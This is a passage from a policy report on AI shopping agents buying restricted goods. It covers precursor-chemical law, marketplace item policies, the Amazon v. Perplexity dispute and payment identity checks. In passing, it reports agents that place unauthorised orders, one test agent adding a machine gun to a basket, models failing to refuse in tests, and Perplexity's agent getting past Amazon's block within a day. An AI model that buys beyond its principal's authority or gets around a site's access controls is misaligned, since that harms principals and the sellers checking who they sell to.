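Innocent buyers could also show some of the suspicious signs. Suppose a school laboratory asks an agent to reorder a chemical without mentioning the experiment. The agent might be vague about the purpose, or be unable to supply an identity document because its provider doesn't let it handle them. Both look suspicious under the EU's list. The seller should ask a person at the school before drawing a conclusion. Otherwise the national contact points could receive many reports about badly configured software, which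 would make the serious reports harder to find.

Checks on quantities hold up better because they depend on the goods and the sales record. They may improve when orders arrive as structured data. But a seller knows only its own sales, so it can't tell whether a modest order is part of a larger total bought from several shops.

The licence is the strongest of the checks because an authority investigates the applicant before any order is placed. It doesn't stop a licence holder's agent from placing an order by mistake or without being asked, but the holder can refuse the parcel if the courier insists on delivering it to them in person.

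### Does the agent's order count as its principal's?

Under the EU regulation, only people, companies and public bodies can be buyers, so an AI agent cannot be the customer. The natural reading is that the principal is the customer, and that the principal's purpose determines whether the sale is lawful. A member of the public doesn't become a professional user by using an agent that describes itself as a purchasing assistant.

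When the customer is a business, the regulation also requires an identified individual who is entitled to represent that business. An AI agent can fill in the customer's statement, but it can't be the person named there, because it has no identity document and doesn't work for the business. A seller who accepts the statement without identifying a human representative therefore appears to break the rule. No court seems to have ruled on this question yet, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

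An agent resembles the student in the Commission's example. It may have the firm's address, tax number and account details and be able to discuss the product competently, but this doesn't show that anyone at the firm authorised the order. A seller who follows the guidelines would ask the employer for confirmation, which would also catch an agent ordering on its own initiative. The one-year exemption weakens this protection, because the seller may have identified the representative months before an agent took over the account.

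The US rules are easier for software to satisfy. For electronic orders of listed chemicals, the seller may identify the authorised buyer by a password or identification number. When the rule was written, a password was reasonable evidence that a particular employee was placing the order. An AI agent may now hold the same password for ordinary reasons. The seller must still confirm the status of a new representative, but will do so only if it notices the new representative.

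Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be binding, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. This helps establish who must pay for an order. But a seller of precursor chemicals is also supposed to find out whether a responsible person wanted the chemical and had a lawful use for it, which the rule leaves open.

An unauthorised purchase is the hardest case. If an agent orders a restricted chemical against its principal's wishes, the delivery could leave the principal with something they are not legally allowed to possess. The EU regulation has no special rule for this. The seller's duties are clearer, since the seller must verify the customer before supplying the chemical, whatever the agent's instructions were.

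The agent provider may be the only company that has seen the principal's real purpose, but these laws give it no clear duty to report. The US duty falls mainly on those who make, distribute, import or export listed chemicals. The EU duty falls on sellers and online marketplaces. The regulation defines a marketplace as an intermediary service that lets buyers and sellers conclude transactions on its own website, or on a seller's website that uses its computing services.

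A chatbot with a built-in checkout might fit that definition if it is used to buy regulated precursors, but an agent that clicks through a shop's website fits it less well. If a provider did count as a marketplace, it would have to look for suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours. The Commission could clarify in its guidelines whether the definition covers such chatbots. It would also have to address privacy, because the regulation rules out a general duty to monitor, and requiring providers to search every shopping conversation for signs of bomb-making would come close to one.

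### How well such controls work on people

Evidence that these checks work is limited, even though the EU has restricted explosives precursors since 2014. The European Commission lists attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives. When the EU replaced the earlier rules in 2019, it conceded that they had not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring precursors. Neither the list nor the admission shows how many attempts the rules stopped, and a person who gives up after a seller asks for a licence may never be counted.

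The best measurements of the effects of precursor controls come from illegal drugs. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied what happened after the US government shut down two suppliers in mid-1995 that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

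The effect was large but mostly temporary. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

This tested the removal of major suppliers, so it can't show whether checking a buyer's identity or asking about purpose works. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), a later study by Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg, comes closer to testing such checks because it examined state restrictions on over-the-counter medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. The restrictions cut the number of drug laboratories in a state by about 36%, but the study found no sign that people consumed less methamphetamine, probably because the laboratories that closed were small and larger producers with other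 sources continued to supply the market.

The fall in small laboratories may be the more relevant result for purchases by agents. A person who uses a shopping agent to buy a dangerous chemical is probably more like someone who bought ingredients at a pharmacy than like a large trafficking organisation, and retail checks seem able to stop some such buyers. But the buyers in the study bought in person from pharmacists, who could look at them and their ID, so the result may not hold for an online seller who receives a scanned ID and a typed explanation.

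The numbers from drug markets are also hard to apply to terrorism. A drug producer needs a continuing supply, so the harm returns once another supplier takes over. Someone planning one attack might need only a single successful purchase, so a control that stops most orders could still fail to prevent the attack. But a delay of several months could give the police time to find that person, particularly if a seller has reported the first attempted purchase.

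### What the EU plans to change

The European Commission was supposed to evaluate the explosives regulation and report by 2 February 2026, but the report does not appear to have been published. In its counter-terrorism agenda of that month, the Commission said only that it was reviewing the regulation. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows the planned revision, the Commission may extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that someone could use in an attack.

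Member states must already send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, with separate counts for online and offline reports. Adding a count for orders placed by agents would be a small change and give regulators their first real figures on the problem. However, sellers would need to recognise the agents, and many can't.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new law on drug precursors, COM(2025) 747. It would cover both trade within the EU and trade with other countries, which two regulations now govern separately, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported in November that two committees of the European Parliament had backed the draft by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions. *BE-ja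 shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët ‘dizajner’*, from the Albanian news site 24 ore, has since reported an agreement between negotiators for the Parliament and the member states. Both sides still have to adopt the text formally.

The version the committees backed would require online marketplaces to verify a seller's authorisation before its listing goes live. Marketplaces would also have to suspend sellers who don't comply or remove their listings, and report unauthorised sellers, or face penalties. These duties are stronger than those marketplaces have under the explosives regulation. They would work equally well whether a person or an agent tried to buy, because the marketplace would have checked the seller before any order arrived. An authorised seller could still supply the wrong customer, so checks on the buyer would remain necessary.

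## Marketplace rules on restricted items and outside agents

Precursor laws cover a short list of chemicals. Marketplaces do much of the daily checking for alcohol, knives, fireworks, medicines and many other risky goods by enforcing their own restricted-item policies. These policies combine the laws of each country where the marketplace delivers with the company's own bans. Some marketplaces have also begun to keep agents out altogether.

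### Checking the listing and checking the buyer

A marketplace first checks the seller. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a marketplace to collect a trader's contact details, identity document and any registration number before the trader lists anything. In riskier categories, many marketplaces also require approval, based on a licence, a safety test or supplier invoices. The marketplace then screens the listings. Software compares titles, descriptions and pictures with lists of prohibited goods, staff review doubtful cases, and customers or regulators report some of what the software misses.

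Once a marketplace removes a listing, neither a person nor an agent can order from it, so this check is equally effective against both.

The remaining checks concern the buyer. A marketplace may refuse to send an item to certain places, cap the quantity per account, or require proof of age or a licence. The seller already has the delivery address and sales record needed to enforce limits on place and quantity, but proof of age depends on what the buyer says or shows, and an AI agent can now make statements on the buyer's behalf.

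Suppose someone tells an agent to order a bottle of whisky from a shop whose website asks visitors to tick a box confirming that they are old enough. Brannon (2026), in *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, points out that these boxes only record a claim and leave the real check for later. A teenager could always tick one, and an agent may tick it to reach the basket without knowing its principal's age. If the order arrives through a checkout protocol, the agent may never load the page with the box.

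A more careful seller compares the buyer's name, address and date of birth with official or credit records. A match shows that an adult with those details exists, but not that the adult wants the whisky. The check had the same limit when people typed in the details themselves.

Couriers check age in person, so an AI agent can't complete the check for the recipient. Louisiana, for example, requires age verification and a signature when alcohol is delivered, and sellers must keep the records for two or three years, depending on who delivers the order. If the courier examines the recipient's ID and takes the alcohol back when the check fails, it makes little difference how the order was placed.

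Brannon, an executive at an online marketing agency, advises alcohol sellers to keep proof that the human may legally buy and proof that the agent followed that human's instructions. The second record could settle a dispute about who placed the order, but it doesn't establish the buyer's age, because a 16-year-old can also sign a mandate. Brannon's more useful advice is to run the age check on the shop's server, where every order has to pass through it, and to send the customer to the shop's ordinary checkout if the agent's channel can't support the check.

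Age is also unusually easy to check on delivery, because a courier can compare the recipient's face with a photo ID and read the date of birth. The courier has no way to tell, for example, whether a chemical is really for a school laboratory.

### How well the checks work on people

Age checks were unreliable well before AI agents began making purchases. For *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors* (2012), public health researchers Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl had people aged 18 to 20, who are too young to buy alcohol in the United States, order from 100 online sellers. They received 45 of the orders. Age verification stopped 28, and the rest failed for other reasons. Couriers checked age inconsistently, and their checks failed about half the time.

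Williams, Ribisl and Jason Derrick found worse results in *Electronic Cigarette Sales to Minors via the Internet* (2015). Buyers aged 14 to 17 made 98 attempts and received 75 deliveries. Only five attempts failed because of an age check, and no courier tried to verify a buyer's age. Congress has since required online sellers of e-cigarettes to verify age and obtain an adult's signature at delivery, so minors may succeed less often today. Both studies are old and American, but they suggest that couriers often skip the age check at delivery, which an AI agent can't complete for a buyer. Regulators would probably gain more from making couriers check ages than from redesigning the online tick box.

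Private gun sellers did much better in an official test. In *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its staff tried 72 times to buy guns through ordinary websites while posing as people barred from having them. None of the attempts succeeded. Sellers refused in 27 cases after learning of the buyer's status and in 29 because they would not ship a gun, and the website froze the account in five.

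The investigators told the sellers that they were barred from buying, so the test measured how sellers respond to a warning, not whether they can discover the problem themselves. It also relied on a conversation between buyer and seller, which an automated checkout doesn't have. An agent might not pass on a detail that would make a human seller refuse.

Screening of listings can also fail. On 31 October 2025, a controversy began in France over child-like sex dolls and weapons for sale on SHEIN, a Chinese shopping platform. Within days, Paris prosecutors were investigating SHEIN, Temu, AliExpress and Wish. SHEIN withdrew the dolls and later banned all sex dolls worldwide. But the disputed products were still accessible in other EU member states two days after SHEIN said it had suspended their sale in France, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting EU consumers against the practices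 of certain e-commerce platforms* (2025).

In that resolution, the Parliament called the EU's system more reactive than preventive, because authorities step in only after a dangerous product has gone on sale. It also complained that details of the EU-based person responsible for a product are often wrong or missing. The resolution was political and gives no rate at which illegal goods get through. In December 2025, a Paris court refused the French government's request to suspend SHEIN's site, calling a suspension disproportionate, but ordered the company not to resume selling sexual products without a proper age check.

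The dolls and weapons were on sale to ordinary shoppers, with no agent involved, but agents could make such failures more harmful. A person who comes across an illegal weapon while browsing may stop and wonder about it, whereas the agent that Ding and colleagues tested put a machine gun in the basket without comment. Agents could also help with enforcement. The European Parliament wants authorities to do far more mystery shopping, and software that can search thousands of listings cheaply would be well suited to finding those worth a test purchase.

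### Buying inside an assistant

When a purchase takes place inside an AI assistant, the agent provider's list of prohibited goods applies in addition to the shop's rules and the law. In practice, buyers can purchase an item only if it is permitted under all three.

These checkouts are still fairly limited. OpenAI opened one in ChatGPT in September 2025. Morton reported in *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”* that the company paused it about five months later. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, citing press reports, says that OpenAI has since reopened it for Etsy sellers and for merchants using the shop-building service Shopify. Google offers a checkout in its search and Gemini assistants for selected merchants' eligible products in the United States, Canada and Australia.

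OpenAI's *Commerce policies* and Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* set out what merchants may not sell this way.

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and tobacco | Banned, along with nicotine products and smoking accessories | Excluded, with anything else that needs an ID check |
| Weapons | Firearms, ammunition and accessories banned; some other weapons banned where the law restricts them | Excluded |
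| Explosives | Banned, and the list names bomb precursors | Covered by Google's general shopping policy, which bans explosive materials |
| Who marks an item as eligible | The merchant, in its product data | The merchant, in its product data |
| Seller of record | The merchant | The merchant |

Both companies avoid having to check buyers' ages by excluding age-restricted goods, so even an adult can't buy wine through either checkout. This is cruder than an age check but much harder for an agent to get wrong, because nobody has to answer a question about the buyer's age.

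OpenAI's explicit mention of bomb precursors is also helpful, though many of these chemicals have ordinary uses and appear in everyday products. A rule against them works only if someone recognises the product, which is an old problem in screening listings. Much of this task falls to the merchant. DataFeedWatch's *Google’s Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)*, a guide from a company that manages product data, tells merchants to leave Google's checkout setting empty or set it to "false" for restricted items. An empty setting keeps the item out, so a merchant who does nothing causes no harm, but one who wrongly marks a restricted item as eligible might, unless Google's own review catches the mistake.

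The seller of record is the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for tax, refunds and any licence. Merchants keep that role under Google's protocol, according to The Keyword. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* explains that merchants selling through ChatGPT receive the order details and can accept or decline the purchase. A merchant whose wine reached a teenager would therefore have little basis for blaming the assistant.

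Marketplaces make responsibility harder to trace. eBay, for example, has told the US road-safety regulator that courts do not treat it as the seller of goods its users list. An order could pass through an assistant and a marketplace whose operators do not consider themselves the seller before reaching a small trader who does.

The assistants' lists also apply only to their own checkouts. Most agent orders on Forter's network now go through shops' own pages, where the shop's policy applies. An agent provider may have told its model not to buy alcohol, but that protection depends on the model refusing, and models often failed to refuse in the Fudan tests.

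### eBay, Amazon and Muse

Some marketplaces would rather keep outside agents off their pages entirely. eBay already prohibited robots and scrapers, and in January 2026 it rewrote its user agreement to name AI agents. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the new terms, which took effect on 20 February. Users need eBay's permission to use buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, or "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

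eBay said it wanted to preserve the experience of human buyers and stop uncontrolled bots from damaging that experience and its revenue, according to Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. The phrase about human review has some safety value, though like any confirmation step it helps only when the principal is honest.

Meta's Muse could browse eBay's listings when it first came out. In November, a user who for several weeks had been getting a daily digest of watches for sale found that Muse could no longer open the site, Apetrei reported in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (2026). eBay did not explain why, but said this was not a blanket ban. It said it permits AI search and some agent-assisted navigation but blocks unauthorised scraping, including the collection of data to train models. On 12 November, Muse's access seemed intermittent.

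Amazon is stricter and blocks outside agents from both browsing and buying. It began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and scrapes account data (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that it securely stores whatever users share.

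Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should do so openly and respect their decision about whether to take part. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement. The comparison is reasonable on openness, because a seller who doesn't know that software is buying can't adjust its checks. But a diner can send a friend to collect a meal without the restaurant's agreement, and many people would say their agent is doing the same.

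The companies hardly mention restricted items in these explanations. They cite security, privacy, scraping and the shopping experience, and some of these problems are real. In October, The Verge found that Muse could be used to hold products on The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. This is a nuisance for other shoppers, and The RealReal then updated its bot controls. But a marketplace's ability to stop such holds is little evidence that it can stop a prohibited sale.

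### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, has tested how far the law supports such bans. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon sued in November.

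Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal anti-hacking law. It had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. In March 2026, a district court thought Amazon was likely to succeed and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused that order eight days later and threw it out on 4 August.

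The appeal turned on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, described the process the judges considered:

1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages, as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions about where to go next, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

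The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer was the one accessing the site. The claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

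McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, noted that the court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before it. A court might well rule differently on an agent that loads a shop's pages from its provider's servers. The Ninth Circuit also left open other claims against Perplexity and said that Amazon may still control access through its terms of service.

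Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider. In a filing summarised by MLex (2026), it warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that website owners are best placed to guard against. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The March order therefore no longer binds Perplexity, but no court has finally decided whether Amazon may keep Perplexity's agent out.

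The move to contract law matters for safety because the contract binds the shopper, while the agent provider usually controls whether the agent identifies itself. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, so Amazon can close the account of a shopper who sends in an agent. Eric Goldman, who runs the law blog that published McCarthy's article, commented that the ruling raises awkward questions about users' own legal exposure. He accepted that websites need legal power to fend off hostile attacks but expected them to claim more than they need.

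Perplexity says the dispute is about advertising. An agent that goes straight to the product doesn't look at sponsored listings. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, as Atkins reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Amazon disputed this and said it was concerned about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

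Amazon has a commercial interest in restricting outside agents. It has developed its own shopping assistant and an agent called Buy For Me, which lets customers shop across other brands from within Amazon's app. When it objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, it is partly objecting to losing influence over what customers see. According to Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025), chief executive Andy Jassy said in late 2025 that Amazon was talking to outside agents and expected to "find ways to partner". If Amazon expects to admit agents on the right terms, it presumably doesn't think they are all too dangerous.

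An agent that conceals itself and handles login details is a risk to customers, even if Amazon also has a commercial motive for objecting because it sells advertising. The appeals court gave more weight to customer choice, finding that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

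### Whether a ban makes purchases safer

A ban probably reduces mistaken and unauthorised purchases on the marketplace that imposes it. If Muse can't press Amazon's payment button, a human has to, and may notice that the agent picked the wrong item. The ban does less to stop a malicious principal, who can place the same order by hand. Doing so is less convenient, and the order still faces the same listing and delivery checks.

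A ban also works only on agents that the marketplace can detect. Amazon can write to, block and sue the large company behind Muse, but an agent that someone runs at home on a downloaded model has no such company behind it. Bans therefore risk excluding mainly the agents whose providers keep records and could answer a regulator's questions.

Excluded agents can shop elsewhere. When Muse couldn't open eBay, it sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. Shopify has opened its catalogue of a billion listings to agents. Forter's figures can't show where Amazon's would-be agent customers went, but orders shifted rapidly towards shops' own pages that autumn, which suggests that agents had plenty of other shops to use.

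It is harder to say whether those shops are less careful. A small general retailer may have no staff to review odd orders and no software to detect agents. But a specialist chemical supplier that telephones new customers may be much safer than a large marketplace, and illegal weapons appeared on SHEIN's pages despite its size. Neither Amazon nor eBay appears to have published how many restricted-item orders came from agents before its ban, or how many it stopped. Without those figures, the safety case for a complete ban is mostly conjecture.

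A narrower rule would address the risk better. A marketplace could let agents buy goods such as books and kettles but require a human to complete the order for anything that needs proof of age or a licence. Google and OpenAI already keep many such restricted goods out of their assistants' checkouts. Marketplaces can apply this rule to agents that use their pages only if they can recognise them, so they have good reason to require agents to identify themselves, even if they let most agents in.

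## Customer identity checks at banks and digital wallets

An agent that gets an order past a marketplace's checks still has to pay for it. The money usually comes from an account at a bank, a card company or a cryptocurrency exchange, and the law requires these firms to know who their customers are. Chemical sellers also have know-your-customer (KYC) duties, but theirs apply to a particular sale, while a bank's apply to the account, so one check when the account is opened may cover thousands of later purchases.

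### What a bank knows about its customer

Before a US bank opens an account, it collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, usually a taxpayer number. It verifies enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It also checks the name against government lists of suspected terrorists and sanctioned people and companies. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it.

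The bank must then keep watching the account. According to the *Supplemental Advisory on Fentanyl* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, a bank has to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, build a risk profile from it and monitor transactions. A bank that knows its customer is a bakery expects payments to flour mills and would notice regular payments to a pharmaceutical exporter. When a bank has reason to suspect that a payment involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose, it must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, the banking equivalent of a chemical seller's suspicious transaction report.

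Customer identity checks verify who holds an account. They don't screen individual purchases, so a customer who passed them years ago can order a restricted chemical without the bank asking what it is for.

An AI agent can't be the customer. FinCEN's rules define a person as an individual, a company or another entity that the law recognises, and software is none of these. So an individual or legal entity has to open any account at a regulated firm that an agent spends from.

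### Paying with the principal's card

A payment is easiest to trace when an agent makes it with its principal's own card. The issuer identified the cardholder when it opened the account and can find the name in its records within minutes. The seller has only the details on the order. Police usually have to send the issuer a legal request, which could take days, or much longer if the issuer is in another country.

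If the principal is malicious, tracing the payment leads to the right person. The trace can mislead when the agent was manipulated or bought something without authority, because the card record looks the same in all three cases. The agent provider's logs are then the best evidence of who asked for what.

FinCEN asks banks to include internet addresses, login times and device identifiers in their reports because these help connect a payment with a person. When an agent runs on its provider's servers, some of these details may describe the provider's machine instead of the customer's phone. Investigators may then also need the provider's logs to identify the customer. This adds a step, but the provider may well have the whole conversation that led to the purchase, which a phone's internet address would not reveal.

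### Paying from a company account

For a company account, the bank can identify the company and its main owners almost at once, but it usually can't identify the employee who told the agent to buy. The company has to work that out from its own records, and several employees may share one purchasing agent. The company could find the answer the same day if it logs each instruction, but it might never be sure if everyone uses the same login.

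Customer identity checks matter most when the customer is a company that is part of the scheme. FinCEN distinguishes shell companies, which typically have no physical presence beyond a mailing address, from front companies, which are working businesses that mix criminal money with ordinary earnings. It found both kinds in the supply chain for fentanyl precursors, sometimes posing as textile, food or electronics firms.

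An ownership check can expose a shell company whose owner is on a sanctions list or has given a false identity. It is less useful against a front company, which has real owners and customers. Banks' own ownership records have become more important in the United States because in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to a central federal database.

### Paying from a stablecoin wallet

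A stablecoin wallet has a public address, which resembles an account number, and a private key, a secret code that signs payments. Whoever has the key controls the money, as Alqithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. A valid signature therefore shows that someone or something with access to the key approved the payment, but not which person was behind it.

Many people leave the keys to their digital wallets with an exchange, which has checked their identity and can trace a payment roughly as a bank can. Others hold the key themselves or give it to their agent, in which case no firm has to open an account for the wallet. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) contrasts this with ordinary finance, where a software agent must go through a firm's customer checks before it can act as a counterparty. Blockchain systems already let software control an address without an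 account at a firm.

Investigators can sometimes identify the owner of a self-held wallet. The blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, shows where the coins came from. If the owner bought them on an exchange, an investigator can trace them back and ask the exchange for a name. If the coins moved from the exchange to the wallet in one transfer, tracing them might take minutes, not counting the wait for the exchange to answer. Tracing can be much harder if the coins have passed through many wallets or through an exchange in a country with weak rules.

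*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed by FinCEN and OFAC (the Treasury office that runs US sanctions), describes how US prosecutors brought a case against $225.3 million in stablecoins after tracing them through hundreds of thousands of transactions. In a smaller case involving drug money, prosecutors filed their complaint in November 2024 and a court ordered the forfeiture in February 2026. Tracing worked in these cases, but the sums were large enough to justify a long investigation. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, and police would probably pursue a payment of that size only if they already had reason to worry about the goods.

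Stablecoins also give investigators an option they don't have with most cryptocurrencies, because many issuers can stop a particular address from moving its coins. Some can also destroy the coins and issue replacements to a victim, although the record of the original payment is permanent and Alqithami writes that blockchain transactions have no "undo button". The issuer doesn't need to know who owns the wallet, but someone has to tell it which address to freeze.

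### How machine payments work

x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol let an agent pay in the middle of an exchange with a website or another program. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, reported that x402 alone had handled more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. Under x402, the server answers a request with its price and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment on those terms, and the agent attaches it to a repeated request. The server then checks the signature and settles the payment, or has a company called a facilitator do both, before sending what the agent asked for.

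None of these steps requires the payer's name. The server obtains a wallet address and confirmation that the payment is valid. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator as submitting the transaction on the agent's behalf. A facilitator is well placed to check the address against a sanctions list, but the basic exchange works without a facilitator.

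The Machine Payments Protocol follows a similar sequence. The service sends a challenge stating the payment required, the agent returns a credential showing that it can pay or has paid, and the service provides access and a receipt. The protocol works with different payment methods, so how much anyone knows about the payer depends on the method used. A card issuer has identified the cardholder, but perhaps nobody has identified the owner of a self-held wallet used to pay in stablecoins.

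Running tabs make the public record less informative. Zhang and colleagues explain that the parties in such systems exchange signed updates privately and later settle the total in a single blockchain transaction. An investigator who looked only at the blockchain would see, for example, that an agent paid a service $40, but not the 900 small purchases behind that total. To see those, the investigator would need the service's own records.

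Some newer designs attach an identity to the agent, which is the aim of KYA. Jiang and colleagues instead examined whether what the principal authorised, what the agent paid and what the service delivered always match. They found 40 previously undocumented faults across four protocols. Fixing these would protect honest principals from paying twice or for the wrong thing, but a malicious principal's purchase could still match on all three.

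### What the law requires of issuers, exchanges and wallets

The United States is still writing its rules for stablecoin issuers. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the national bank regulator finished its main rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. The Treasury proposed that rule in April, and it would apply 12 months after the final version comes out, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

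A further proposal, from June, covers customer identification. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects a final version in 2027, with compliance due in 2028 and about 50 issuers covered at first. Until then, issuers have the lighter duties of money transmitters, which include procedures for verifying customers and collecting identifying details for transfers of more than $3,000.

FinCEN's June proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), would count only people who deal directly with a stablecoin issuer as its customers. Most users never deal with the issuer directly, because they get their coins from an exchange. In one of the proposal's examples, someone who sends stablecoins from a self-held wallet to a vendor to buy goods is not the issuer's customer. The principal of an agent that did the same would not be a customer either.

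FinCEN and the bank regulators considered a wider duty for issuers to identify everyone who ever held their coins, anywhere in the world, but rejected it as "nearly impossible" to carry out. That seems right, because when coins change hands without the issuer's direct involvement, the transfer runs through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, and the issuer receives nothing it could use to verify an identity. But the issuer still controls the smart contract, so the Treasury's April proposal would require it to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, including ones between people it has not identified.

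EU law and the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that coordinates policy on money laundering, also put the main duties on firms that handle other people's money.

| | United States | European Union | FATF standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Money-transmitter duties now; identity checks on direct customers proposed | Must be a bank or e-money institution if the coin tracks a single currency, with the same money-laundering duties | Covered when it acts as a financial firm or crypto service provider |
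| Exchange or hosted wallet | Must have procedures to verify customers; collects identifying details for transfers over $3,000 | Must identify customers and send payer and recipient details with transfers of any size to other providers | Must identify customers and pass on payer and recipient details, with simpler rules allowed up to $1,000 or €1,000 |
| Self-held wallet | No identity check for a direct payment to a shop | No check if no provider takes part; above €1,000, a provider must assess whether its own customer controls the wallet | No direct duty on the wallet's owner |

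Self-held wallets are the weak point for identity checks on agent purchases. If an agent pays from a self-held wallet and the shop receives the money in one, the transaction may not involve any regulated firm. If the shop uses a payment company, that company has identified the shop but not necessarily the buyer. Identifying the buyer then depends on the information the shop asked for and the delivery address.

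Large exchanges generally identify customers when they sign up, however much they go on to spend, so the thresholds matter less than they might seem to. Foreign exchanges with little or no duty to identify customers are a bigger gap. FinCEN and OFAC cite estimates in a 2025 FATF report suggesting that most illicit activity on blockchains now uses stablecoins. This doesn't mean that most stablecoin payments are illicit.

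### What monitoring can catch

A bank that can't see the goods may still notice that a payment makes no sense for the customer. For example, FinCEN's 2024 advisory listed warning signs for banks and payment firms. It concerned criminal groups in Mexico that bought fentanyl precursors and equipment, mostly from suppliers in China.

The most useful warning sign for agent purchases is a mismatch between a customer's business and its payments. FinCEN gives the example of a company that does not appear to be in the chemical or pharmaceutical trade but whose transactions suggest it is buying precursors. A bank can spot this without a list of the goods if it knows what the customer does and who it pays, and it often knows both.

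Other signs concern the companies themselves, such as an importer with little or no online presence, or several apparently unrelated importers that share a phone number. FinCEN warns that no single sign is conclusive, and that a bank should consider the customer's history and normal practice in the trade. A textile firm, for example, may have a good reason to pay a chemical company for dye.

Customer identity checks remain largely useful for spotting unusual payments when an agent does the buying. If a bakery's agent pays a chemical exporter from the bakery's account, the payment is as unusual as it would be if the baker had made it. But agents could make such payments harder to spot in a few ways.

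An agent that compares dozens of shops for every order will probably buy from more suppliers, and more unusual ones, than its principal would. The bank then has a less precise picture of the principal's normal spending, so an unusual payee stands out less. Agents also make many tiny payments for data and computing, often in stablecoins. FinCEN lists low-value and virtual-currency payments as a warning sign, but only when they go to chemical or pharmaceutical businesses for no apparent legitimate purpose. A bank that ignored those conditions would flag many harmless agents.

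The signal weakens most when another company stands between the customer and the seller. A bank that sees its customer add money to a digital wallet may not see whom the wallet pays. The wallet company sees the payee but may know less about the customer's business, so each company has only part of the information needed to compare the payee with that business. Digital wallets caused this problem before agents used them, and it will grow if agents make most of their purchases through wallets.

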